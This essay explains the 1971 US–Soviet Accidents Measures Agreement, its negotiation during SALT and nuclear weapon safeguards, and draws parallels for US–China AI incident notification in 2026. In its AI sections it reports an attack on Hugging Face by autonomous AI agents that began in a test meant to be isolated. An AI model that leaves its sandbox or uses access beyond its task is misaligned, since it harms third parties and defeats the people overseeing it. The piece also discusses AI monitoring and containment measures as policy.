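# The 1971 US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement as a model for AI incident notification

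## What the 1971 agreement says

The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, or Accidents Measures Agreement, is a pact of nine brief articles between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments signed it in Washington on 30 September 1971, and it took effect the same day. Each government promises to guard its own nuclear weapons against accident and misuse, to tell the other at once about certain dangerous or unexplained events, and to announce some missile launches beforehand. The agreement does not limit either side's weapons. It grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US–Soviet negotiations on nuclear arsenals that began in 1969. The same problem has now come up for artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent*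 (2026) and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

### The fear of an accidental war

Both governments feared a nuclear war that neither leader had chosen. A technical fault, a human mistake, a misread event or an unauthorized act could start one, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which prints the text with a short history. A long-range missile needed about half an hour to cross from one country to the other, so leaders who mistakenly believed an attack was under way would have had little time to discover their error.

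Unauthorized use means the use of a weapon by someone who lacks the authority to order it, such as an officer who launches a missile without instructions from the political leadership. An early warning system is the set of radars and satellites a state uses to detect missiles launched at it. The system shows tracks on a screen and flashes of heat, and people have to decide what caused them. In a command post, an attack, an accident on the other side and a fault in one's own equipment may look much alike for the first few minutes. Much of the 1971 agreement is meant to let one side tell the other which of these it is seeing.

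The means of doing so already existed. The hot line, formally the Direct Communications Link, had connected Washington and Moscow since 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed the need for it. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, it carried text between teletype machines by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. There were almost no rules about when to use it, beyond the idea that it was for emergencies. In a working paper of December 1962, the United States had argued that listing the situations beforehand was neither necessary nor desirable. The 1971 agreement filled part of that gap by naming events after which one government must notify the other.

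### The nine articles

The main promises are in Articles 1 to 4. A State Department summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) groups them into three areas: domestic safeguards, immediate notification of dangerous events, and advance notice of launches. The other five articles cover unclear cases, means of communication, and the operation of the agreement itself.

In Article 1, each party undertakes to maintain and improve its arrangements against accidental or unauthorized use of its own weapons, but only "as it deems necessary". A party that thought its existing locks and procedures good enough could therefore change nothing and still comply. It also does not have to tell the other side what those procedures are.

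Article 2 is much stricter. Each party must notify the other "immediately" of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. A notification here is a message from one government to another that something has happened or is planned. Because the duty covers "unexplained" incidents, a government may not wait until it knows the cause before notifying the other. Read literally, the duty would also cover an incident with a third country's bomb if one party learned of it, since the wording does not limit the duty to a party's own weapons.

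The same article imposes a second duty, which applies only to the party whose weapon is involved. That party must immediately make "every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. A government that did all it could and failed would not have broken this promise.

Under Article 3, the parties must notify each other, again "immediately", when their missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems or the communications that serve them. Telling a rival about an unidentified object is useful because the rival may be able to explain it. Interference is worrying because an attacker might well begin by disabling the other side's radars, so an ordinary radar fault can look like the start of an attack. As in Article 2, the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, here specifically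 one "between the two countries".

Article 4 requires notice "in advance" of planned missile launches if the missile will travel beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party. The article does not specify how far in advance the notice must come or what it must contain, so a bare warning an hour before the launch would apparently have been enough. A 1988 US–Soviet agreement was far more exact. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, it requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact.

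Article 5 covers "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents", in which each party agrees to act in a way that makes the other less likely to misread its actions. This duty is vague, and the rest of the article is optional. Each party "may inform the other Party or request information" when it thinks the aim of averting nuclear war warrants it, but neither has to volunteer information or answer a request. Any government could have done this without an agreement, though a question asked under Article 5 is perhaps harder to take as an accusation.

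Article 6 requires the parties to make "primary use" of the hot line for urgent messages and lets them send other messages through any channel they choose, including embassies. Article 7 requires them to consult on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments. Article 8 gives the agreement unlimited duration, and Article 9 brings it into force on signature, without ratification.

The agreement's more urgent duties have less clear triggers. Articles 2 and 3 require notification "immediately," but whether the duty has arisen depends on a hurried estimate of risk. Article 4 is lax about timing, but its trigger is geographic, and the other side can often check it because a missile flying toward a country tends to show up on that country's radar.

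### Who decides that an event is serious enough

Articles 2 and 3 require notification when an event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". This threshold, the agreed level of seriousness at which the duty to notify begins, is fairly low because the word "could" makes a possible risk enough. It still excludes many events. If a fire reached a bomb store in the middle of one country and the staff knew at once what had happened, a detonation might be possible, but people abroad would be unlikely to mistake the fire for an attack, and the government could reasonably keep quiet about it. The same fire aboard a submarine off the other side's coast would be a much harder case.

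Articles 2 and 3 do not specify who judges whether an event meets the threshold. They have no wording like "as it deems necessary" in Article 1 or "in its view" in Article 5, so one could argue that the drafters chose not to leave this judgment to each party's discretion. On that reading, which seems to be the better one, the threshold is a question of fact, and a government that did not report a dangerous event would have broken its promise even if it believed at the time that the event did not meet the threshold.

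The government that knows about the event has to assess it within minutes, and no court, commission or third country takes part. The other side may never learn that there was anything to report. If it does, the agreement offers it only the consultations of Article 7, which the parties hold "as mutually agreed", so either can decline. Each side therefore judges its own case, and has reasons to say nothing. Giving notice about a weapon means admitting a failure, and giving notice about a radar track reveals something of what the radar can see.

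Basing notification on an estimate of risk also has advantages. A fixed list of reportable events would have forced each side to describe its weapons and sensors in some detail to the government it most wanted to hide them from. The risk threshold also keeps minor mishaps off a hotline that both sides need to take seriously.

### What the text leaves out

The nine articles give neither side a way to check on the other. They require no inspections or sharing of records, and they set no penalty for failing to send a notice. The agreement defines no terms, so each government decides what "immediately", "unidentified objects" and "signs of interference" mean. Apart from the launches in Article 4, it doesn't describe the things a notice should cover. It has no end date and no withdrawal clause.

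Some of these gaps are common in agreements of this type. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) places the hot line among "confidence-building measures", steps meant to make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their forces. According to the article, such measures often lack verification and enforcement, and a state can easily drop them. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces required by the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

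The 1971 agreement has held up better, at least formally. The parties reaffirmed their 1971 obligations in the 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (United Nations text), which gave the two capitals another link for sending notices. Russia Matters lists the 1971 agreement as still in force in January 2020. That does not show that either side sent every notice it owed, since an agreement with no inspections or penalties is easy to keep in force.

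### From nuclear incidents to AI incidents

An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior causes or threatens serious harm. A recent example is the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* attributes it to an autonomous swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions through tools, such as running code or using websites, with little human intervention. If the target had been a Chinese government network, Beijing would have had to work out whether an American company had lost control of its software or the American government had ordered an attack.

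The example also involves companies, which the 1971 agreement did not have to consider. Governments held the nuclear weapons, but companies build and run most advanced AI models. A company's report to its own government is not a notification in the 1971 sense, which means notice from one government to the other, but a government needs such reports to have anything to pass on.

Several of the 1971 duties already have rough counterparts in proposals for AI, though each counterpart runs into some difficulty. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports two sets of proposals from September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a shared definition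 of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* mentions two things that governments might report to each other: rogue AI systems detected anywhere in the world, and actions by an autonomous system that could be mistaken for an attack.

| Duty in 1971 | Possible AI counterpart | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
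| Keep up one's own safeguards (Article 1) | Each government makes sure that humans control its country's most capable AI systems | The two sides may use the same words for different levels of control, as Jiang warns in The Straits Times |
| Notify of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident (Article 2) | Report an AI agent's action that could pass for an attack | The other side may not believe that the action was an accident |
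| Render the weapon harmless (Article 2) | Shut the system down and cut off its access | Copies may go on running elsewhere, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public |
| Notify of unidentified objects and of interference (Article 3) | Warn of a rogue AI system of unknown origin, or of AI tampering with warning networks | No radar exists for AI, and a warning may betray how a government found out |
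| Give advance notice of launches (Article 4) | Announce tests of powerful systems that could affect the other country's networks | A test has no flight path, so it is hard to know which ones to announce |
| Avoid being misread, and ask if in doubt (Article 5) | Ask whether strange activity on one's networks comes from the other country's AI | The government that receives the question may not know what its companies are running |
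| Use the hot line for urgent messages (Article 6) | Use the incident channel of September 2026 | An automated exchange may escalate before officials can send a message |

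## How the agreement was negotiated during SALT

The accidents agreement began as a side subject in talks on strategic weapons. President Lyndon Johnson announced in July 1968 that the United States and the Soviet Union would hold these talks, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia a month later prevented them from starting then, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. SALT opened under Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon. The first session ran in Helsinki from 17 November to 22 December 1969 and was mostly exploratory, according to Russian Life (2007). The delegations learned each other's views and agreed to keep the talks private. The main negotiations began in Vienna in April 1970.

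Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation opposite Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet one. In Washington, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, met privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Smith had little freedom to act on his own. In the first round he had to clear his statements with Washington, as Tal notes in *SALT begins*. He also did not always know what Kissinger was discussing. Editors at the Office of the Historian, which publishes the State Department's official record of US foreign policy, found a "dialogue of miscommunication" in the exchanges between Smith and Kissinger. The delegations drafted the accidents agreement, but the White House decided what it could cover and when Smith could finish it.

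### The Soviet list of April 1970

Semenov raised accidental war early in the Vienna round, asking on 30 April 1970 for "organizational and technical measures", taken jointly and individually, against accidental and unauthorized launches. He also wanted the two governments to settle what they would do after such a launch, and to make it less likely that a "provocative attack" by a third party would lead to war. His only concrete example was a geographic limit on patrols by ballistic missile submarines. Smith (1970), in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation*, told Nixon on 6 May that the delegation would present the American views the following week.

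Parts of this list reached the final text. Article 1 repeats the phrase "organizational and technical" for the arrangements that each government must keep up, and Article 2 sets out what a government must do about its own errant weapon. The remaining items met American resistance or dropped out, and the most contentious was the third-party attack.

### The "provocative attack" by a third country

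A provocative attack is a strike by a third country that sets the two superpowers against each other. If a missile of unknown origin destroyed an American city, Washington would probably suspect Moscow first and might retaliate before it learned otherwise. Strategists have called a war started this way a catalytic war.

The obvious third country was China, which had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. In June 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum describing a Soviet idea for a limited agreement, under which each side could keep missile defenses only against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside that sentence, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. His comment was about missile defenses rather than accidents, so it is only indirect evidence of what Semenov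 had in mind, but worry about China would account for both Soviet proposals.

Semenov then tried a less formal approach and handed Smith a note on the subject at a concert. Kissinger raised the note with Dobrynin on 9 July 1970. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said it seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance" between the two governments against countries that had committed provocative acts. Washington was studying the technical means of notification, and he expected no great difficulty with them. But he said the cooperation the Soviets had in mind would change the postwar international order. He added that Nixon thought this question too political for SALT and wanted to handle it at a higher level.

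Dobrynin gave way on the wording at once. He said that the delegation in Vienna had written the note, that he had had doubts about it, and that the clause would not become a sticking point. But he also said that the major political fact for Moscow was an agreement on provocative attack, whatever its individual clauses. This suggests he was not dropping the subject, and he may have hoped to keep the idea without the offending language. When Kissinger offered to discuss the larger political question elsewhere, Dobrynin evaded the offer and said he was prepared to talk about the Middle East. This account comes from Kissinger's record of the meeting, which may make the Soviet side sound more accommodating than it was.

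The American objection is easy to understand in hindsight. A pact against provocateurs would have put the United States on the Soviet side of the quarrel with China when Nixon wanted better relations with Beijing. Kissinger flew there secretly in July 1971. The pact would also have treated Britain and France, two American allies with nuclear weapons, as third countries.

The third-country problem remained after the clause was dropped. A missile from a third country would appear as an unidentified object on both sides' radars, so the duty to notify in Article 3 could cover it, but neither government has to help the other against the country that fired it. The two governments addressed nuclear incidents caused by others again in a 1985 common understanding.

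### Other proposals that dropped out

Three more ideas came up in the Vienna round and have no place in the nine articles:

- Joint systems. Smith gave the American reply on 12 May 1970. Washington had first told him to revise his draft so as to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems" for accidental or unauthorized launches, according to a declassified US government paper at the National Security Archive (1973). A joint system would presumably have meant shared equipment or shared data, and so a look at the other side's sensors and command arrangements. Under the final text the two governments exchange messages and nothing else.
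- Launch on warning. This is the practice of firing one's own missiles as soon as the early warning system shows an attack, before the incoming warheads land. The American delegation considered it highly desirable that neither side should feel compelled to rely on it. Semenov told the meeting of 15 May that a statement of his, apparently on this subject, was unrelated to accidental, unauthorized or provocative launches. The connection is in fact very close, since a false alarm is most dangerous to a country that would fire on the strength of it. A promise about launch on warning would, however, have touched each side's war plans, which neither was likely to open to the other.
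- Limits on submarine patrols. Semenov's one concrete example would have kept missile submarines out of certain waters. That is an arms limit in all but name, because it restricts where a government can keep its weapons, and it probably had no chance in a text meant to leave forces alone.

Each omission made the agreement easier to sign. The omissions also explain why the agreement deals so heavily with messages. Notification was the part that both governments could accept without changing how they armed themselves or whom they sided with.

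### The two working groups

The delegations gave the detailed work to two special working groups, which met alongside the main talks. According to FAS, one group dealt with exchanging information, so that a nuclear incident would cause less uncertainty and misunderstanding. It produced the accidents agreement. The other looked for ways to improve the hot line between Washington and Moscow. By the summer of 1971 the groups had resolved the major issues, and the delegations sent both drafts to their governments.

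The hot line group's work became a separate agreement, which the two governments signed on the same day as the accidents agreement. It added two satellite circuits to the cable and radio links of 1963. The United States was to arrange one through the Intelsat system, and the other was to use Soviet Molniya satellites. Each country was to have its own ground terminals. The new circuits were meant to make the hot line more reliable, because the existing cable crossed several countries and a break anywhere along it could have cut the main connection during a crisis.

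The Accidents Measures Agreement and the hotline modernization agreement depend on each other, because one government cannot notify the other "immediately" if the line is down. The satellite circuits did not enter service until 1978, so for more than six years the governments had to meet the new duties with the old equipment.

When Kissinger and Dobrynin spoke in July 1970, Kissinger expected little trouble over notification, and Dobrynin offered to drop whatever the Americans disliked. The agreement still wasn't signed until 1971, almost fifteen months later, partly because the details took time to work out and partly because the larger SALT talks held it up.

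### The decision to sign separately

The main dispute in SALT was whether to limit defensive and offensive missiles together. The Soviet government wanted an early agreement on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the interceptors and radars that defend against incoming missiles. The United States refused to limit defenses unless the same deal limited offensive missiles. On 9 July 1970, Kissinger defended this position to Dobrynin by pointing to new Soviet SS-9 and SS-11 missile sites. He argued that if the United States gave up its defenses while those forces grew, a Soviet first strike could destroy the Minuteman missiles that the United States relied on for retaliation. Dobrynin asked why they should not still sign a partial accord, and Kissinger rejected the idea.

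In the same conversation both men treated accidental war as one part of the eventual SALT agreement. Kissinger was prepared in principle to discuss it, and said that the American concern was to keep the defensive and offensive limits together. That concern did not rule out a separate text on accidents. A separate ABM accord would have given Moscow what it most wanted and left Washington with less to trade for limits on the SS-9. An agreement to send messages gave away no such advantage, though it carried the milder risk that reaching easy agreements early would leave fewer inducements for the hard ones.

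Meanwhile the main talks were going badly. On 8 July 1970, the day before Kissinger saw Dobrynin, his aide Winston Lord forwarded him a memorandum. Lord thought its forecast was negative enough to raise the question of why the United States would want a SALT agreement at all. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII, SALT I, 1969–1972* titles its chapter on August 1970 to 20 May 1971 "From Stalemate to Breakthrough". Kissinger opened the way on 9 January 1971 by proposing to Dobrynin an ABM agreement tied to a freeze on intercontinental missiles. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would negotiate on that basis.

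Nixon released the accidents text less than three months later. His instructions in the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), a memorandum of 4 August, allowed Smith to tell the Soviet delegation that the United States was ready to conclude an agreement "without waiting for the completion of other agreements in SALT". Smith could initial the working group's text once Washington had approved it. Initialing shows that the negotiators regard a text as finished, but it does not bind their governments. Signature had to wait until the administration had consulted its allies and Congress. Smith was to ask for Soviet views on timing and procedure, but Nixon kept the final decision on both, and on publicity, for himself.

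A day earlier Helmut Sonnenfeldt, of Kissinger's staff, had described these to Kissinger as "new instructions" for a "separate" agreement. The phrasing suggests that until then the Americans had assumed the text would wait for the rest of SALT, though neither memorandum contains a reason for the change. The consultations with allies are easier to explain, because allied governments had cause to be nervous of any private US–Soviet arrangement about nuclear incidents, especially after the Soviet proposal on third countries. Congress had less formal power than usual because Nixon had chosen an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The two governments signed the agreement eight weeks after the instructions.

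### Whether the small agreement helped the large one

The governments signed the accidents agreement in September 1971, about eight months before they signed the two main SALT accords on 26 May 1972. Those accords were much heavier commitments. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, one confined each country's ABM systems to two areas and the other capped the overall level of its offensive missile forces. People who favor modest first steps between rivals can cite this sequence as evidence that the smaller agreement built the trust the larger ones required.

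The two governments announced the basic trade between defensive and offensive limits on 20 May 1971, more than four months before they signed the accidents agreement, so the agreement cannot have produced that breakthrough. The breakthrough is at least as likely to have helped the agreement, since Washington had less reason to hold back an easy text once Moscow had accepted linking the two kinds of limit.

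The accidents agreement was also easier to conclude because it required neither side to give up a missile, a radar or a patrol area, and the negotiators had already removed the clauses that would have been politically difficult. The main accords needed another year of bargaining after the breakthrough, and the ABM Treaty then had to pass the Senate. Two governments that wanted something to sign would naturally sign the text that was already finished.

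The Soviets had a reason to want something to sign. Around the turn of 1970–71, Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow's main concern in SALT was to have some progress, and that a September summit would then make sense, according to another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian. Nixon announced the summit on 12 October 1971, twelve days after the agreement was signed in Washington, and it took place in Moscow in May 1972. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but it is consistent with the agreement being valuable partly because it showed that the talks could produce results.

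A weaker version of the small-steps argument is still plausible. The working groups gave officials from both sides experience of turning a draft into a signed text, which may have made the last months of SALT easier. But in Kissinger's talk with Dobrynin, the hard bargaining was about missiles and interceptors, and the two men treated accidents as something they could settle without much trouble. If anything, the larger negotiation made the smaller one possible by supplying the delegations, regular meetings and a committee in Washington that wrote the US delegation's instructions.

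### The same conditions between Washington and Beijing

The US–China incident channel of September 2026 has one of these advantages, in that it requires little of either country. It does not limit their AI systems, and it publicly commits them to even less than the 1971 text did, because the two governments have published no rules for it and so have not publicly agreed to report any particular event. Both also have reason to fear an accident that looks deliberate, as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed.

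AI has the same third-party problem, and it is probably worse. In 1970 only a handful of governments could have staged a provocative nuclear attack. Today a criminal group with an open-weight model might cause an incident that Beijing blames on Washington, or the reverse. China, the most likely target of the Soviet proposal, is now one of the parties, and a US–China duty to act together against third parties' AI would raise Kissinger's old objection that it was a form of alliance. Other governments would more easily accept a duty only to share information, as they did in 1971.

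The United States and China, however, have announced no counterpart to SALT for limiting AI, so an agreement on incidents could not borrow drafters and deadlines from larger talks. One benefit is that neither government can hold the incident rules back as part of a bigger package. But nobody can treat the notification channel as the first product of a process already under way, which is roughly what the accidents agreement was.

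In 1971 officials finished the text and Washington approved it before the signing, whereas in 2026 the governments announced the channel before settling its rules. Kissinger thought that the mechanics of notification would be simple and that the political meaning of cooperation was the hard part. For AI the mechanics may be harder, because leaders in both capitals have accepted the idea of warning each other, but their officials still have to decide what counts as an incident and how a government would learn of one inside a private company.

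## Each side's own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use

In the U.S. Department of State's text of the 1971 agreement, Article 1 commits each government to maintain its "existing" arrangements for guarding its nuclear weapons, but lets each decide how far to improve them. By 1971 the United States had spent a decade building such arrangements.

The safeguards serve two conflicting aims. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate in any other circumstances. Locks that prevent unauthorized use can also stop a soldier with a valid order from using the weapon, so American officers at first opposed them.

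### Locks, people and weapon design

Coded locks grew out of worry about American weapons stationed abroad. The U.S. Department of State's early-1960s *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* describes two aircraft carrying American nuclear weapons. They stood behind a fence, with guards outside and one US serviceman inside who had custody of both weapons. Censors have removed the name of the force that could have flown off with the bombs, but it was evidently not American. Messages also took four hours to get through. Stern explained that worry about command and control had led to a "permissive link" device.

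That device, now called a permissive action link, is a coded lock on the weapon itself. Someone who has the bomb but lacks the code cannot arm it. Later versions use six-digit codes and shut down after a limited number of wrong attempts, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that the US military strongly opposed the locks because officers resented the idea that they could not be trusted and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. Congress wanted tighter control over the weapons in Europe, and President John F. Kennedy ordered the military to install the locks. The generals accepted them because they could place locked weapons closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

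A lock on a nuclear weapon mostly delays unauthorized use, and it cannot stop misuse by people authorized to hold the code. The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (5 August 2026) requires design features that allow timely authorized use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. It also calls for research into technology that would make a stolen weapon useless unless someone remanufactured it, which suggests that today's devices do not always achieve this.

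Outsiders also cannot tell how seriously a military treats its codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the launch code for American Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for years. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused the locks on weapons with other controls, so the story is poor evidence against permissive action links. But if Blair was right about the launch controls, the Air Force had made its own safeguard worthless, and Moscow would have had no way of knowing.

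The two-person rule covers people with legitimate access. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to recognize an incorrect step by the other. This guards against a lone saboteur and simple error. It does not help if both people agree to break the rules, or if both correctly carry out an order that should never have been sent.

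Screening is meant to make it unlikely that people with nuclear duties will conspire to use a weapon without authorization. Before assigning someone to these duties, the U.S. Department of Defense requires a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of personnel records and qualifications, and an interview. Officials repeat the evaluation periodically and remove people who no longer meet the standard. However, they can only predict what a person will do, and a reliable person can become unreliable between evaluations.

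Weapon designers guard against accidental detonation mainly by isolating the parts that set off the weapon from stray electrical energy, such as lightning or a power surge in a crash. Barriers around those parts open only to particular signals, one of which a person must enter. Other components are designed to fail early in a fire, so that the weapon becomes inoperable before the barriers give way. Safety standards limit the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its enabling signals to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each credible accident.

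An accident may set off the ordinary explosive inside a warhead and scatter plutonium without a nuclear blast. Some warheads contain an explosive that is much harder to set off, but it is heavier and bulkier, so designers cannot use it in every warhead. A Department of Energy order requires two independent measures against every credible route to an unintended detonation during work on the department's weapons, but it also states that the word "prevent" implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed".

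A nuclear war could still start by mistake even if all of these safeguards worked. If a president gave a valid order because of a false warning, the codes would be correct, two reliable people would be at their posts, and the weapon would detonate as designed. Article 1 therefore could not replace the notification duties in Articles 2 and 3.

### What Washington let Moscow learn

Soviet leaders had their own interest in American locks. According to Bellovin, they were extremely afraid of the Germans, and American nuclear weapons were stationed in West Germany. The locks could reassure Soviet leaders only if they knew about them, which gave Washington a reason to talk. Washington also had a second reason, because every Soviet weapon without such a lock was a danger to the United States as well.

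In December 1962, a few months after Kennedy's order, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, explained the purpose of the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. By most accounts, he did this partly so that Soviet officials would hear about the locks and adopt their own. The Soviet Union did develop coded controls, but the speech may have had little to do with it, because Moscow had always kept tight control over its officers and had its own reasons to want locks.

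The United States disclosed the idea of the locks but kept the engineering secret. When Bellovin wrote about them in 2004, more than forty years after Kennedy's order, he was still obtaining documents through freedom of information requests. The secrecy is fairly easy to explain, since details of a lock help anyone who wants to get past it, and a full description could reveal something about the warhead because the lock sits close to the firing system. Much the same is true today: the Department of Energy's rule about two independent measures is public, but the attachment with the detailed requirements against deliberate misuse is classified.

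Article 1 did not require either side to disclose anything, so it did not change what they kept secret. Anything Moscow learned about American safeguards after 1971 came from what Washington chose to publish or from Soviet intelligence.

### AI safeguards in late 2026

AI developers have safeguards with roughly the same purposes, though most of them are newer and less settled:

- Access limits keep dangerous abilities away from most users, as a coded lock does. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would restrict the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Such limits do not stop an approved tester from misusing the model, and they do little about a model that causes harm while its own developer is running it.
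- Isolated test environments let a developer try out a model's abilities, including harmful ones, without contact with real networks. They correspond to the barriers inside a warhead. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test that was supposed to be isolated.
- Monitoring means recording what AI agents do and stopping them when they go beyond their task. It is the nearest thing to the two-person rule. One difficulty is scale, since agents can take far more actions than people can read, and developers increasingly have to use other AI models as the second pair of eyes.
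- Weight security protects a model's trained parameters from theft. The Department of Defense has two principles for the physical security of nuclear weapons: deny unauthorized access and, if that fails, regain control immediately. Only the denial carries over to AI. A thief who copies a set of parameters leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and recovering one copy does not show that there are no others.

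Staff screening carries over to AI most directly, but it only covers people, and an AI agent can do damage that no employee intended. No AI safeguard has a standard like the one-in-a-million limit on the chance of a nuclear detonation per accident. Weapon designers can test how a component behaves in a fire, but an AI agent responds to its surroundings in ways its developer may not have foreseen, so even after a thousand tests without a failure, the developer would know rather little about an unusual case.

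Most leading companies gather these measures in a safety framework, which sets out which abilities would be dangerous and what protection each requires. The company writes the framework, decides whether a model has reached a threshold and can change the rules. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, changed its framework in February 2026, dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor. Under the revised policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. This discretion is close to what the 1971 agreement gave each government, which was to maintain and improve its safeguards "as it deems necessary".

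The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Donald Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, adds modest safeguards. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Article 1 of the 1971 agreement did not require an external auditor. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas the 1971 agreement bound two governments under international law. China is not a party and has no recourse if a company ignores the accord.

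Private contractors do much of the American nuclear weapons work too. The U.S. Department of Energy writes its safety requirements into their contracts, appoints groups to evaluate hazardous operations, and requires a senior official's approval when an operation lacks the second independent measure. The September accord does not give any official comparable power over an AI company.

### Whether an unverified pledge is empty

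One objection to Article 1 is that it includes no checks or penalties. Both governments had good reasons to guard their weapons before signing, so on this view the article recorded what they were already doing, and an AI version would also record existing practice.

Defenders reply that a pledge helps officials within the government that makes it argue for safety. Safety usually competes with readiness, cost and speed, and an official who wants better locks or a slower schedule can cite a signed commitment even after the leadership changes. A government would also be embarrassed to weaken its controls openly after promising a rival to maintain them.

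The history of the locks gives some support to both views. Officials did need outside help against their own military, which accepted the locks only after pressure from Congress and a presidential order. But this happened nine years before Article 1, and the generals were won over by a military advantage. American safeguards are still changing. In 2026 the Department of Energy replaced safety rules dating from January 2023, but the stated reason is the "potentially unacceptable consequences" of an accident. It is hard to find an American decision about locks or screening that depended on the promise to Moscow, and Soviet decisions are even harder to trace.

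The wording also limits how officials can use the article. The government could always reject a proposed safeguard by saying it does not deem it necessary. An official trying to stop a cut would have a better case, because "maintain" is firmer than "improve". The pledge probably had a little force, but its main use was to defend existing safeguards.

This matters for AI because the existing safeguards are weaker and the incentives are different. No nuclear power gained much from leaving a bomb easy to steal. AI companies likewise want to keep rivals from stealing their models, so they would protect the weights without a pledge. But monitoring every agent or delaying a release is expensive and may put them behind competitors, as Anthropic's change of policy suggests. A copy of Article 1 would have the least effect on monitoring and release decisions. It would be more effective if each government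 also published the standard it meant to maintain, as the United States does for much of its nuclear work. Officials, auditors and the other government could then cite a specific rule.

### Exchanging test methods

The United States and China have gone a little further than Article 1 by planning to discuss their safeguards with each other. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that he expected the two countries to tell each other how they test advanced models ahead of a release and how they make sure that people stay in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

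One worry is that safety methods can also help others build more capable systems. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, a developer needs realistic tasks and a way to score the results, and another developer could use both to train a better attacker. A detailed description of a test also shows what the test leaves out. Better control can also make a technology more useful. The generals accepted locks on nuclear weapons because they could then place the weapons nearer the front, and a company that can monitor its agents reliably will trust them with more work.

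Each country is exposed to the other's badly tested models. A Chinese laboratory that finds a dangerous ability before release and restrains it protects American networks as well as Chinese ones. Neither government gains if a criminal group obtains an advanced model, either. According to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026), Bessent said in May that a protocol on best practices should keep such models from non-state actors.

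The nuclear practice of publishing the standard and classifying the design is a workable model for AI. The governments could tell each other which abilities are worth testing for, when testing should happen, and how senior the person approving a release must be. They could keep secret the test tasks, the results for particular models, and the details of how companies protect their model weights. This division would be less clear than it was for nuclear weapon locks, because a good test consists mostly of its tasks. A description without them may tell an experienced laboratory little it does not already know. Even after a complete exchange, neither side could check whether the other used what it had learned.

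Politics may narrow the exchange further. In May Bessent said that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", and doubted that they would be happening if China were as far ahead. The leader in a technology has more to teach and risks more by teaching it, so American willingness could shrink along with the lead. Washington also tightened its efforts to keep advanced chips from China only days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough. In the later remarks reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent discussed keeping humans involved in military decisions and chip sales, but did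 not mention the exchange of test methods.

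## The duty to notify and to render a weapon harmless

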